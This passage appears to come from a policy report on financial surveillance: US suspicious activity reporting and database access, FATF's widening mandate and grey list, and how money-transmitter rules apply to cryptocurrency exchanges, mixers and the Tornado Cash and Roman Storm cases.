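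The proposal does not change the 2003 rule, so an immigrant could still use that number to open a personal account but not to identify herself as a company's owner. The 2003 rule may change next. The May 2026 executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026) gave regulators 180 days to consider stricter identification of customers generally. It asked them to take account of the risks of consular identity cards, which foreign governments issue to their citizens abroad.

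## Suspicious activity reports and government access to them

Once a bank has identified a customer, it must watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the government. The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 gave the Treasury the power to require these reports. In 1996 the Treasury and the bank regulators replaced various older referral forms with a single form, the suspicious activity report (SAR).

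Banks already reported cash transactions over $10,000, but criminals knew the threshold and split their deposits to stay under it. According to *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), the authorities left the word "suspicious" vague on purpose. Launderers could not learn exactly which transactions banks would report, and banks had to keep studying how laundering works. The vagueness also lets officials change what counts as suspicious without writing a new rule.

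### From alert to report

A SAR usually starts with an alert from monitoring software. The engineer's two $9,000 deposits might trigger one. An analyst compares the transactions with what the bank knows about the customer, then closes the alert or passes it to someone who decides whether to file a report.

Under federal regulations, a bank must file a suspicious activity report if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading a BSA requirement, or that the transaction is out of character and has no reasonable explanation. For other suspected crimes, the threshold is $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect and $25,000 if it can't. Crimes by the bank's own staff have no minimum. Money transmitters generally must report transactions of $2,000 or more. US consumer prices doubled between 1996 and 2024, so the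 $5,000 threshold is now worth half as much in real terms as when it began.

A bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it detects the suspicious facts, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports*.

The 1992 Act also protects banks from lawsuits by the customers they report. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a bank must have acted in good faith to get this protection. A mistaken report takes some of an analyst's time, but a bank that fails to report can be fined millions of dollars. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the agency imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties for BSA violations that year.

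### What the bank may tell the customer

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which the banking regulators also signed, explains why a SAR is kept secret from its subject. Disclosure could alert a suspect, discourage banks from filing, or endanger the people who file.

The statement distinguishes a SAR from the facts behind it, so a bank may discuss a transaction's dates, amounts and parties with the customer, even if a well-informed customer could infer from them that the bank has probably filed a SAR. Regulators issued this clarification after commenters asked how banks could talk openly to customers during a fraud investigation. They also tied it to a 2025 executive order against "debanking", which means closing accounts for political, religious or similar reasons.

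The statement does not change the law or require a bank to explain anything, so a law-firm commentary on Mondaq seems to go too far in suggesting that customers may now be entitled to a much more useful explanation.

An explanation may not help a customer much when a bank closes their account. Johnson (2024), a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against these rules, describes Bryan Delaney, a New York bar owner. In 2023 his bank closed his business and personal accounts, along with those of his wife and business partner. The bank told him it closed them because the bar regularly deposited cash in amounts under $10,000, but that was how much the bar took in. The bank could not have told him whether it had also filed a SAR, so he had no way to correct one.

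### Why higher fines can make reports less useful

Takáts built an economic model of the bank's decision. Let β be the probability that a transaction is money laundering, given what the bank has seen. Filing a report costs the bank c. If it doesn't file, the government may still uncover the laundering, with probability I, and then fine the bank F. Silence therefore has an expected cost of β × I × F, and the bank files when

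β × I × F > c, or equivalently β > c / (I × F).

A higher fine makes the right-hand side smaller, so the bank files on weaker suspicion. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports every transaction. A report then carries no information, because a reported transaction is no more likely to be laundering than the average transaction.

The following example uses invented numbers. A bank handles a million transactions, of which 1,000 are laundering. Its analysts strongly suspect 2,000 transactions, and 400 of those are laundering. They suspect another 18,000 less strongly, and 400 of those are also laundering. The remaining 980,000 look normal, but 200 of them are laundering. Each report costs $100, and the government has a 5 percent chance of discovering an unreported case of laundering. Investigators have time to examine 1,000 reports, which they choose at random.

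| Fine per missed case | Bank files when suspicion exceeds | Reports filed | Reports that involve laundering | Cases found in 1,000 investigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 200 |
| $200,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 800 (4%) | 40 |
| $20 million | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 |

The bank reports twice as many launderers with the $200,000 fine as with the $20,000 fine, but investigators catch a fifth as many. Laundering is so rare that even with the lowest fine, when the bank reports only its strongest suspicions, four in five reports concern innocent transactions.

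Fines can also be too low, because a bank that risks little will not pay to monitor its customers. Takáts finds that a suitable range of fines exists only if monitoring is not too expensive relative to filing. If laundering is rare and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time, monitoring a transaction can cost up to about eight times as much as filing a report. Above that limit, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee per report, which would make them more selective.

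A bank that has to write a long justification each time it decides not to file a suspicious activity report may find it easier to file. Banks had complained about this, and guidance from 2025 says they don't need to document those decisions, according to Mondaq.

The model relies on investigators being unable to tell strong reports from weak ones. In practice, SARs include a written account of the suspicion, and many investigators start with a suspect and look up the name. According to FinCEN, only 11.7 percent of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened in fiscal 2025 began with a BSA report, but 88.6 percent had at least one report on the main subject. Thousands of weak reports on other people do little to hinder an investigator who is looking up a name.

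The empirical evidence is mixed. Takáts points out that in the decade before 2006, American fines and reports rose while money laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model, but prosecutors' priorities also changed after 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful reports, though an Italian inspection is a much milder threat than a billion-dollar American fine.

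Over-reporting probably wastes less investigative effort than the model implies, because weak reports do no harm to investigators who search the database. This use is worse for customers, since a report on an innocent person stays in the database for others to search.

### Yearly filings and who can search them

About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, which gives these totals:

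| Fiscal year | Suspicious activity reports | Currency transaction reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

The 2025 figure is about 13,000 SARs a day. Ten filers produced about 45 percent of the SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, so the alert settings that a few large institutions choose strongly affect the total. Filers give terrorism as the reason in 0.013 percent of SARs, according to Anthony, or roughly 600 a year at the current volume.

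In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could search the reports through FinCEN's tool, up from 432 the year before. The agencies included regulators and national security agencies as well as police. Over 12,000 people had access in fiscal 2024. Users ran 2.52 million searches through the tool in 2025, and certain federal agencies ran another 61.38 million through their own systems. A single automated check of a long list could account for thousands of searches, so the total is a poor measure of how many people officials looked up.

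Johnson points out that officials can search FinCEN's database without a warrant or even reasonable suspicion. Their agency must sign an agreement with FinCEN that sets the terms of use, and staff may search only as part of their official duties. Johnson thinks these rules leave too much room for abuse. He cites a raid on a Los Angeles safe-deposit business, after which officials ran every box holder's name through the database to help justify seizing the contents.

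Oversight is weakest in the systems where agencies run most of their searches. In March 2023, nine federal agencies had agreements to download the data, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. These agencies can combine the reports with their own databases, and about 96 percent of the 2025 searches took place in their systems. FinCEN can record who views which reports in its own tool, but it does not track how agencies use the downloaded copies. The agencies have to keep their own access logs.

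GAO has also encouraged wider access. In 2020 it reported that over 85 percent of federal law enforcement agencies could search the database directly, but only 54 percent of state agencies and 1 percent of local ones could, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. GAO wanted FinCEN to identify which agencies without direct access could benefit from it and contact them. The recommendation is reasonable for an auditor that sees unused data as waste, but it adds users without anyone having to propose a new purpose for the data.

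Nobody knows very well how useful the reports are. GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies largely did not track how they used the reports, so FinCEN could not tell banks which ones had helped. FinCEN surveys its users instead. About 90 percent of respondents call the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that people who receive free information will nearly always say they value it.

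Better data exist on the use of cash reports. From 2014 through 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of the currency transaction reports filed in that period. Yet nearly all the agencies with direct access told GAO that they used these reports and considered them important. Both findings make sense if investigators look up specific reports as they need them, which would leave most unread.

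The cash form also grew, according to the same GAO report. When electronic filing became mandatory in 2013, FinCEN added fields such as the customer's gender and the business's industry code, because law enforcement had said these fields would help with searches. The fields are optional, but under official guidance banks are expected to fill them in if they know the answer, and 77 percent of forms give a gender. GAO later estimated that about 60 percent of agencies rarely or never used that information.

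### Section 314(a) requests

An investigator can also search records that banks have never reported. Through a section 314(a) request, the investigator can have FinCEN ask thousands of financial institutions whether they hold accounts or transactions of a named subject.

Originally only federal law enforcement could ask. FinCEN opened the system to other agencies in 2010, according to FinCEN's *314a Supporting Statement* (2025). State, local and European Union law enforcement agencies can now use it, as can FinCEN and other parts of the Treasury. A fact sheet from FinCEN (2025) explains the process:

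1. The agency certifies that its investigation is based on credible evidence of terrorist financing or money laundering.
2. FinCEN reviews the request and posts the subject's name and identifying details on a secure portal, in batches every two weeks.
3. Each institution searches for accounts the subject held in the past 12 months and for other transactions in the past six.
4. It has two weeks to report a match. If it finds nothing, it does not reply.

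A match is only a lead, and the agency still needs a subpoena or other legal process to get the account records. However, no judge reviews the agency's certification before thousands of institutions search for the name.

In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects, and institutions returned 64,259 matches. NPR's *How the White House is targeting the left using a post-9/11 playbook* (December 2026) counted nearly 9,600 requests between late 2002 and the end of September 2026, with 32 percent of them in fiscal years 2024 to 2026, about an eighth of the period. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2025) put the total at 8,219 by 30 September 2025, so fiscal 2026 added a little under 1,400 requests, almost 30 percent more than fiscal 2025.

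Terrorism now accounts for a small share of section 314(a) requests, at 5 percent in fiscal 2025. A FinCEN fact sheet archived in February 2013 lists 404 terrorism cases among 1,854 requests, or 22 percent. That fact sheet already gave cigarette smuggling and investment fraud as examples of suitable laundering cases. These uses are within the law because Congress included money laundering in section 314(a) from the start, even if the public case for the power was about terrorism.

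Jason Blazakis, a former State Department official who worked on terrorist financing, told NPR that the government's campaign against drug cartels likely explains the jump in laundering requests. The government has designated more than 20 cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organizations. He also suspects that scrutiny of left-wing protesters contributed. Court filings show that agents made a request about a labor union.

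The available figures fit the cartel explanation but cannot confirm it. FinCEN processed 872 requests between 30 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, 51 about terrorism and 821 about money laundering, based on the later total in ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). A request about a cartel and one about a protest group could both be counted as money laundering. FinCEN did not answer NPR's questions about which crimes the requests concerned.

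Cheaper searches probably matter too. Jamal El-Hindi, a former FinCEN official, told NPR that the tool's designers worried mainly about overwhelming banks, and expected investigators to save it for serious and urgent cases after trying other methods. The certification requirement remains, but better software has since made searches faster and cheaper, so the burden on banks is largely gone as a reason for restraint.

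### New targets under existing powers

The Treasury can also issue a geographic targeting order, which requires businesses in a named area to keep extra records or file extra reports. The order can last up to 180 days, and the Treasury can renew it. Congress created this power in 1988 to target drug money.

The orders that lowered the cash reporting threshold along the Mexican border are of this kind. *Financial Surveillance Is Expanding Before Our Eyes* (Anthony, 2026) notes that the $1,000 version covered 126 zip codes with 3.2 million residents. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said the reports would help investigators pursue criminal networks. A few days later, she could not tell Congress how many criminals investigators had caught through the orders. When the current order expires in March 2027, FinCEN will have kept some version of this "temporary" measure in place for almost two years.

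FinCEN can change what banks look for nationwide by publishing an alert, without new legislation or a new regulation. An alert describes warning signs and often gives a code for banks to include in related SARs so that investigators can find them. In fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN, banks and other filers used such codes in about 1,250 reports on fraud involving a pandemic tax credit, 320 on Hamas and 250 on evasion of export controls.

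In January 2026 the Treasury began to focus on fraud against government benefit programs, after cases such as Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota scheme that took an estimated $250 million from a child nutrition program (Bhaskaran 2026, *Treasury Targets Fraud*). FinCEN sent investigative demands to money services businesses in Minnesota and published alerts about public or charitable money that leaves an account quickly, often for another country. The Treasury also began to train more federal, state and local officers to use SARs in fraud cases. Bhaskaran expects closer scrutiny of banks that serve nonprofits.

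Extending suspicious activity reports to fraud is a fairly modest step, because large frauds usually involve laundering the proceeds and Congress added fraud risk to the Bank Secrecy Act's stated purposes in a 2020 law. The burden falls on honest charities that send money abroad, because their normal payments resemble the warning signs of suspicious activity.

Anthony, a critic of the May 2026 executive order, reads it as calling on banks to use SARs to report people they suspect of being in the country illegally. The order's declared aim is to stop illicit finance. Using SARs this way would depart further from their anti-money-laundering purpose, because a person's immigration status does not show that their money comes from crime.

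An August 2026 FinCEN analysis of suspicious activity reports shows how banks and money transmitters look for human smuggling. The law firm Orrick (2026) lists some common indicators from the reports, including transfers along known migration routes and heavy cash use near the southwest border. In 59 percent of the reports from money services businesses, one reason for filing was that the business could not verify how the sender and recipient were connected. A cook in Houston who wires cash to a cousin in Guatemala could easily match that description. Far more people send money to relatives than pay smugglers, so most of those who match will probably be innocent.

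## How the Financial Action Task Force widened its mandate

Banks in most other countries have duties much like the American ones, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards and lists countries that fall short of them. FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to write a report on money laundering. Its standards now also cover terrorist finance, weapons programs, tax crime and cryptocurrency, and about 200 countries have committed to them.

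### A report due in nine months

G7 leaders announced the task force at their Paris summit in July 1989. Their declaration, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, lists it last under the heading "Drug Issues", after measures such as helping farmers replace illicit crops. The task force was to review what countries had done to keep launderers out of banks, consider further measures and report by April 1990. The sentence that sets out this job refers to money laundering in general and does not mention drugs, so its wording gave FATF a broader purpose than the heading suggests.

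The task force's first members were 15 countries and the European Commission. In 1990 they agreed on 40 recommendations about criminal law, the duties of banks and cooperation between governments. In 1991 they began checking whether members were following them, according to FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019).

### Predicate offences

A predicate offence is the crime that produces laundered money. Moving money to hide its origin counts as laundering only if the money came from a crime that the country's laundering law covers. In 1990 the Task Force recommended that countries cover drug crime.

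In the revised text, *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996), FATF told each country to extend the offense to the proceeds of "serious offences". Each country could still decide which crimes were serious, so the Commonwealth's *Combating Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* overstates the change when it describes it as covering all crimes. FATF also said in 1996 that countries should require banks to report suspected criminal money. The 1990 version had let countries either require such reports or merely permit them.

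In 2003, FATF set a minimum list of crime categories that every country's money-laundering laws must cover, which left countries much less choice over which crimes to include. It added tax crimes in 2012. The current list also includes murder, piracy, insider trading and environmental crime, according to *FATF 40 Recommendations*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service.

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $300,000 a year but reports only $200,000 to the tax office. His bank finds out when he submits his tax return with a loan application. If the country's reporting duty covers only laundering, and tax crime is not on the criminal code's list of predicates (the crimes whose proceeds can be laundered), the bank has nothing to report. Then the legislature adds tax crime to the list. The bank must now treat the same deposits as possible laundering, report them and keep the report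 secret from him. The existing monitoring and record-keeping duties also apply, with the same penalties. The legislature has done this without passing a new surveillance law or changing the wording of the bank's reporting duty.

Tax crime also makes the bank's job harder. A drug dealer's cash is already the proceeds of crime when it reaches the bank, but a restaurant's takings are lawful income until the owner files a false return, perhaps a year later. The bank usually doesn't see the return, so it has to guess whether the owner evaded tax.

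This mechanism matters less where the reporting duty already covers every kind of crime. American banks must report money they suspect comes from any illegal activity, so a new predicate offense in US law mainly changes what prosecutors can charge. Similarly, if a compute rule required providers to report any suspected crime, their duty would grow with the criminal code, while a duty to report one named risk would stay the same until someone amended it.

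### Money for a future crime

FATF could not deal with terrorism just by adding it to the list of predicate offences, the crimes whose proceeds can be laundered. It had defined laundering as processing criminal proceeds to disguise their origin, but a terrorist may use legitimate wages or donations to pay for an attack that has not yet happened.

In October 2001, the month after the September 11 attacks, FATF issued eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing. It told countries to criminalize such financing, freeze terrorists' assets and require banks to report transactions they suspected of a link to terrorism. One recommendation, now Recommendation 8, covered charities, and some governments have since used it against their critics. Banks now had to consider where money was going as well as where it had come from. That is hard to judge from an account. The 9/11 Commission's staff,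 for example, concluded that no bank should have reported the hijackers.

FATF widened its mandate again in 2012, in response to the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea. The new Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has sanctioned over weapons of mass destruction. Banks compare names with a list and block the matches. They do not have to judge whether a customer is suspicious, so the task is more sanctions enforcement than crime detection.

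### New businesses and a permanent mandate

In its 1996 recommendations, FATF asked governments only to "consider" extending the duties to businesses outside finance. By 2003 the recommendations applied to what FATF's *The 40 Recommendations* calls "certain other businesses and professions", including casinos, lawyers, accountants and estate agents.

In July 2018 the G20 finance ministers asked FATF to clarify how its standards applied to cryptocurrency. That October FATF amended its recommendation on new technologies to cover virtual assets, such as Bitcoin, and the firms that trade or hold them for customers. In June 2019 it added detailed requirements, including the "travel rule", under which these firms pass customer details along with a transfer. FATF already had a basis for these changes, having told countries in its 1996 text to watch for technologies "that might favour anonymity".

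US banks report all currency transactions above $10,000, but this practice did not become a global standard. In 1996 FATF only asked countries to consider the "feasibility and utility" of reporting all currency transactions above a fixed amount.

Until 2019 FATF operated for fixed terms, and its ministers had to decide each time whether it should continue, according to a description on LatestLaws. The last term ran from 2012 to 2020, but in April 2019 the ministers made the mandate open-ended. *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) explains that FATF had "evolved from a temporary forum to a sustained public and political commitment".

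Under the 2019 mandate, FATF responds to new threats identified by the Security Council, the G20 or FATF itself. It can also take on any new task its members agree on, provided that the task fits the mandate, FATF has something particular to add, and nobody else is doing the work. Members decide by consensus, so a determined objector can block an expansion. Before 2019, FATF would have expired unless ministers renewed it, but now a member that wants to end it has to persuade all the others.

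### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

FATF has recently loosened some standards and tightened others. In February 2025 it revised Recommendation 1 to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, so that more people can get accounts. In June 2025 it tightened Recommendation 16, which covers the information that must accompany cross-border payments. In June 2026 it changed Recommendation 6 so that terrorism sanctions do not block humanitarian aid (FATF 2026), following exemptions the Security Council had already adopted.

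FATF now focuses on fraud, the priority of the British presidency that began in July 2026. It calls fraud the largest and fastest-growing source of illicit finance and estimates that scams took nearly $500 billion in 2024–2025. In October 2026 members approved a report on scam compounds, where criminal groups force captive workers to defraud people online. They also agreed to review countries with large cryptocurrency sectors and publish the results in June and October 2027, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). FATF did not need a wider mandate for this work because fraud was already a predicate offence.

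### How the recommendations bind

A country has to adopt much of the system before it can join the task force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), an applicant must already criminalize laundering the proceeds of drug trafficking and other serious crimes, and require financial institutions to identify customers and report suspicious transactions. It must also be strategically important and commit to implementing all 40 recommendations within about three years.

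Members then examine one another in mutual evaluations. Officials from other countries read a country's laws, visit, and grade both the laws and their results. The current round produced its first reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. Each country evaluated in this round gets a list of key actions to complete within three years. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to countries that are not FATF members.

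A country with serious failings may go on the grey list, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". Côte d'Ivoire's case shows the steps, which allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes:

1. FATF listed the country in October 2024 for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions.
2. The government agreed to an action plan. It strengthened bank supervision, gave authorities better access to information on company owners, and increased laundering investigations and prosecutions.
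3. In June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete and approved an on-site visit.
4. After the visit, FATF removed the country on 30 October 2026.

The black list is for the most serious cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against the first two and to apply closer checks to business with Myanmar.

Poor countries find the standards hardest to meet. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that evaluators had found low effectiveness in 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Members agreed that month to tailor assessments for countries with little capacity.

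Rich members can more easily ignore the standards. In 2019, FATF's ministers urged every country to implement FATF's standards on beneficial ownership, but in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government. Two months later, FATF adopted its new evaluation of the United States, for publication in December. A bad grade would probably do the United States little harm, because foreign banks need dollars.

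### What a listing costs

Banks use the grey list when they judge risk, but domestic law sets the checks they must make. Grey-listing does not oblige a bank to cut anyone off, and it does not require US banks to run extra checks on every customer with a link to the country (The National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026). It harms a country when thousands of banks and investors decide for themselves to slow payments, ask for more paperwork or refuse business.

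Economists disagree about how large the damage is. In the 2021 IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Misa Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to select control variables, to separate the effect of listing from other influences on investment. They estimated that capital inflows were on average 7.6 percent of GDP lower when a country was on the grey list, even though the list formally requires little of banks. The estimate may be too high. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors may be leaving because of that weakness, which control variables can only partly capture.

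Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a more modest effect in a 2016 working paper for the Center for Global Development. They used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. In a 2017 article on bank secrecy in offshore centers, Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general effect of FATF blacklisting on cross-border bank flows.

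These studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Listing probably does some harm to most countries and a great deal to a few, and 7.6 percent of GDP is an unreliable estimate for any one of them. But a government threatened with listing doesn't know how much harm its country would suffer, so the threat can lead it to change its laws even if the average harm is small.

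### Members' needs or the organization's own

A favorable reading of this growth is that members gave FATF new threats to address because the same tools worked against them. Marshall Billingslea, then FATF's president, told ministers in April 2019 that the body had started with 16 members and a focus on drug trafficking and organized crime, and had since grown to 38 members and taken on terrorist finance (FATF, 2019). Most of the additions followed an outside event or request, such as the September 11 attacks or the G20's request on cryptocurrency. The tools also carry over, since a record of who owns an account helps an investigator whether the crime is drug dealing or fraud.

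A less flattering reading is that FATF already had a staff and a process, and looked for more work for them. In 1998 it reviewed its own future and asked its ministers to support the conclusions, which began with the need for continued action, according to FATF's *Ministerial Meeting Statement on Money Laundering*. In 2016 it began another review, to strengthen its "institutional basis, governance and legal status", according to its report to the G20, FATF (2019). The open-ended mandate followed that review. An organization would be unlikely to conclude from such a review that it should close, and FATF has never dropped a major threat from its mandate after adding it.

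Some of the outside demand also began with FATF's own members. One FATF principle is that countries must criminalize all types of terrorist financing. Billingslea counted it as an achievement of 2019 that member nations had got the Security Council to write this principle into binding international law. FATF's mandate in turn includes helping countries carry out the Council's resolutions on terrorism.

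Outside threats better explain when FATF added to its mandate, while the organization's own interests explain why it never removed anything. The two are hard to separate because FATF's decision-makers are mostly officials from finance ministries and similar agencies, which gain powers at home when the standards widen. An official whose legislature has refused a new rule can help write it into the standards in Paris, then tell legislators at home that the country risks a poor evaluation without it.

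## Cryptocurrency exchanges, mixers and software developers

The United States applied its AML rules to cryptocurrency businesses in 2013, five years before FATF wrote them into its standards. FinCEN concluded that the existing legal definition of a money transmitter, which covers companies such as Western Union, also covered firms that trade Bitcoin for dollars, so Congress did not have to pass a new law.

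### What makes a business a money transmitter

Under federal regulations, a money transmitter accepts "currency, funds, or other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and sends it to another person or place by any means. FinCEN added the words about substitutes in 2011. A money transmitter must register with FinCEN and meet the usual duties of a covered business. The regulations exempt companies that only supply the communication or network services a transmitter uses, such as a phone company.

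In its guidance, FinCEN (2013) sorted people who deal in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. A man who buys Bitcoin and spends it on a laptop is a user and has no duties. If he starts a business selling Bitcoin for dollars, he becomes an exchanger. An administrator issues a virtual currency and can withdraw it from circulation. FinCEN concluded that exchangers and administrators are generally money transmitters.

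FinCEN (2019) then applied the definition to many other kinds of business, including cryptocurrency kiosks, payment processors and wallets, which are programs that hold the keys to a person's coins. The agency presented this as a consolidation of existing rules that created no new requirements. Whether a wallet provider counted as a money transmitter depended largely on who controlled the coins. A company that holds customers' coins is a money transmitter, but JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory* explains that a company that supplies a wallet and only adds a second authorization key is not, because it lacks "total independent control" over the money.

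The set of covered businesses thus grew through interpretation, although the interpretation was a natural one. An exchange does much the same job as Western Union, and Bitcoin fits the phrase "value that substitutes for currency" well. Congress endorsed the reading in January 2021 by adding similar words to the BSA, almost eight years after exchanges came under the rules.

### The travel rule

Since 1996, a financial institution that sends $3,000 or more for a customer has had to pass the customer's name, address and account number to the next institution. FinCEN confirmed in its 2019 guidance that this requirement, known as the travel rule, applied to cryptocurrency.

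A Bitcoin transaction has no fields for a customer's name and postal address, as a bank's wire message does. It shows an amount and the sending and receiving Bitcoin addresses, which are strings of characters. Exchanges therefore had to set up separate channels to send each other the identity data. The rule works only if a covered business receives the transfer. When a customer moves coins from an exchange to a wallet she controls herself, known as an unhosted wallet, no institution receives the data.

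FinCEN tried to close this gap in December 2020. It proposed that banks and money services businesses keep records of transactions above $3,000 with unhosted wallets and report those above $10,000. They would have had to collect details about the other party, often a private individual who was not their customer, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026). The advocacy group Coin Center called this a double standard. It had a point, because a bank does not ask a customer withdrawing $5,000 in cash for the address of the person she plans to pay.

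The law firm Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* dates the end of the proposal to August 2024, but FinCEN (2026) announced the formal withdrawal only on 5 October 2026.

### What a mixer does

Cryptocurrency transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. If an employer pays a programmer in Bitcoin, a colleague who knows her address may be able to see her balance and where she has sent money. A mixer makes this harder by combining many people's coins and letting each person withdraw the value they put in, less any fee, so that an observer cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. This can protect the programmer's privacy or help a thief hide stolen coins.

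The operator of a custodial mixer takes possession of the coins and later pays them out. The operator can turn customers away, keep records, answer a subpoena or steal the money. FinCEN treats such operators as money transmitters. Its 2019 guidance relied on a 2007 ruling about a company that helped online shoppers pay anonymously, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory*. Courts have readily accepted these cases. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, after a dispute about where prosecutors could try him and how reliably they had linked him to the service (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

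Tornado Cash, which Storm and two other developers launched in 2019, is instead a set of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits coins in a shared pool, and the contracts later release coins to anyone who presents a cryptographic proof of having made a deposit. The proof does not reveal which deposit it was. Nobody approves the withdrawal or holds the coins in between. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their ability to change or stop the main contracts, so after that they could not block a thief's deposit or return the coins to the victim.

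FinCEN's guidance seemed not to cover such developers. When a company asked whether producing software for buying virtual currency would make it a money transmitter, FinCEN (2014) replied that producing and distributing software is not in itself money transmission. The 2019 guidance kept the distinction between a service that accepts and retransmits coins and a supplier of software. But FinCEN also wrote that when a decentralized application transmits money, the definition of a money transmitter could apply to its owners or operators, and it did not explain who operates a program that nobody can switch off.

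### The sanctions and *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*

In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use the service. The Treasury said it had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean government hackers. The $7 billion appears to include all the money that passed through the service, lawful or not. When prosecutors charged Storm a year later, they alleged more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds.

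Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury with funding from Coinbase. One of them had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. A district judge in Texas sided with the Treasury, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the ruling in November 2024.

The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The appeals court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can stop others from using it. Nobody could stop anyone from using the unchangeable contracts, and North Korean hackers could still use them after the sanctions.

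The Treasury also argued that its own regulations define property to include contracts and services. The judges said that a contract requires an agreement between at least two parties, and a "smart contract" of this kind has no second party. They did not see the code as a service either, because a service involves someone doing work for someone else, and the code was only a tool that people used. They conceded that the outcome left a gap in sanctions law but said Congress would have to fill it.

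The ruling covered only contracts that nobody can change, so a developer who keeps control of the code is more exposed to sanctions than one who gives it up. This follows from the wording of the 1977 law, but it's awkward for policy because a mixer is most useful to North Korea when no one can stop it.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025 (The Block, *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule*, 2026) but left Roman Semenov, one of its founders, on the list. A court had ruled that the government could not sanction the code, but the ruling did not protect its developers.

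### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York charged Storm in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. They alleged that he knowingly helped criminals conceal their proceeds, including hundreds of millions of dollars that the Lazarus Group took from Ronin, a network for an online game, and that he kept the service running after the Treasury sanctioned it. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge and deadlocked on the other two, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

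Storm's conviction rests on a criminal statute with its own definition of money transmitting. That definition refers to transferring funds for the public "by any and all means" and, unlike FinCEN's guidance, does not mention control. In 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected the argument that the charge should be dismissed because Storm never held users' money. The statute also makes it a crime to transmit money one knows is linked to crime, whether or not the business needed to register. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped their claim that Storm had failed to register and proceeded only on the claim that he knowingly transmitted such money.

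The verdict therefore does not require developers of a noncustodial mixer to register with FinCEN or identify their users, but it may push them toward identifying users anyway. A developer who learns that thieves are using the tool risks prosecution unless he screens them out or stops running any parts he still controls.

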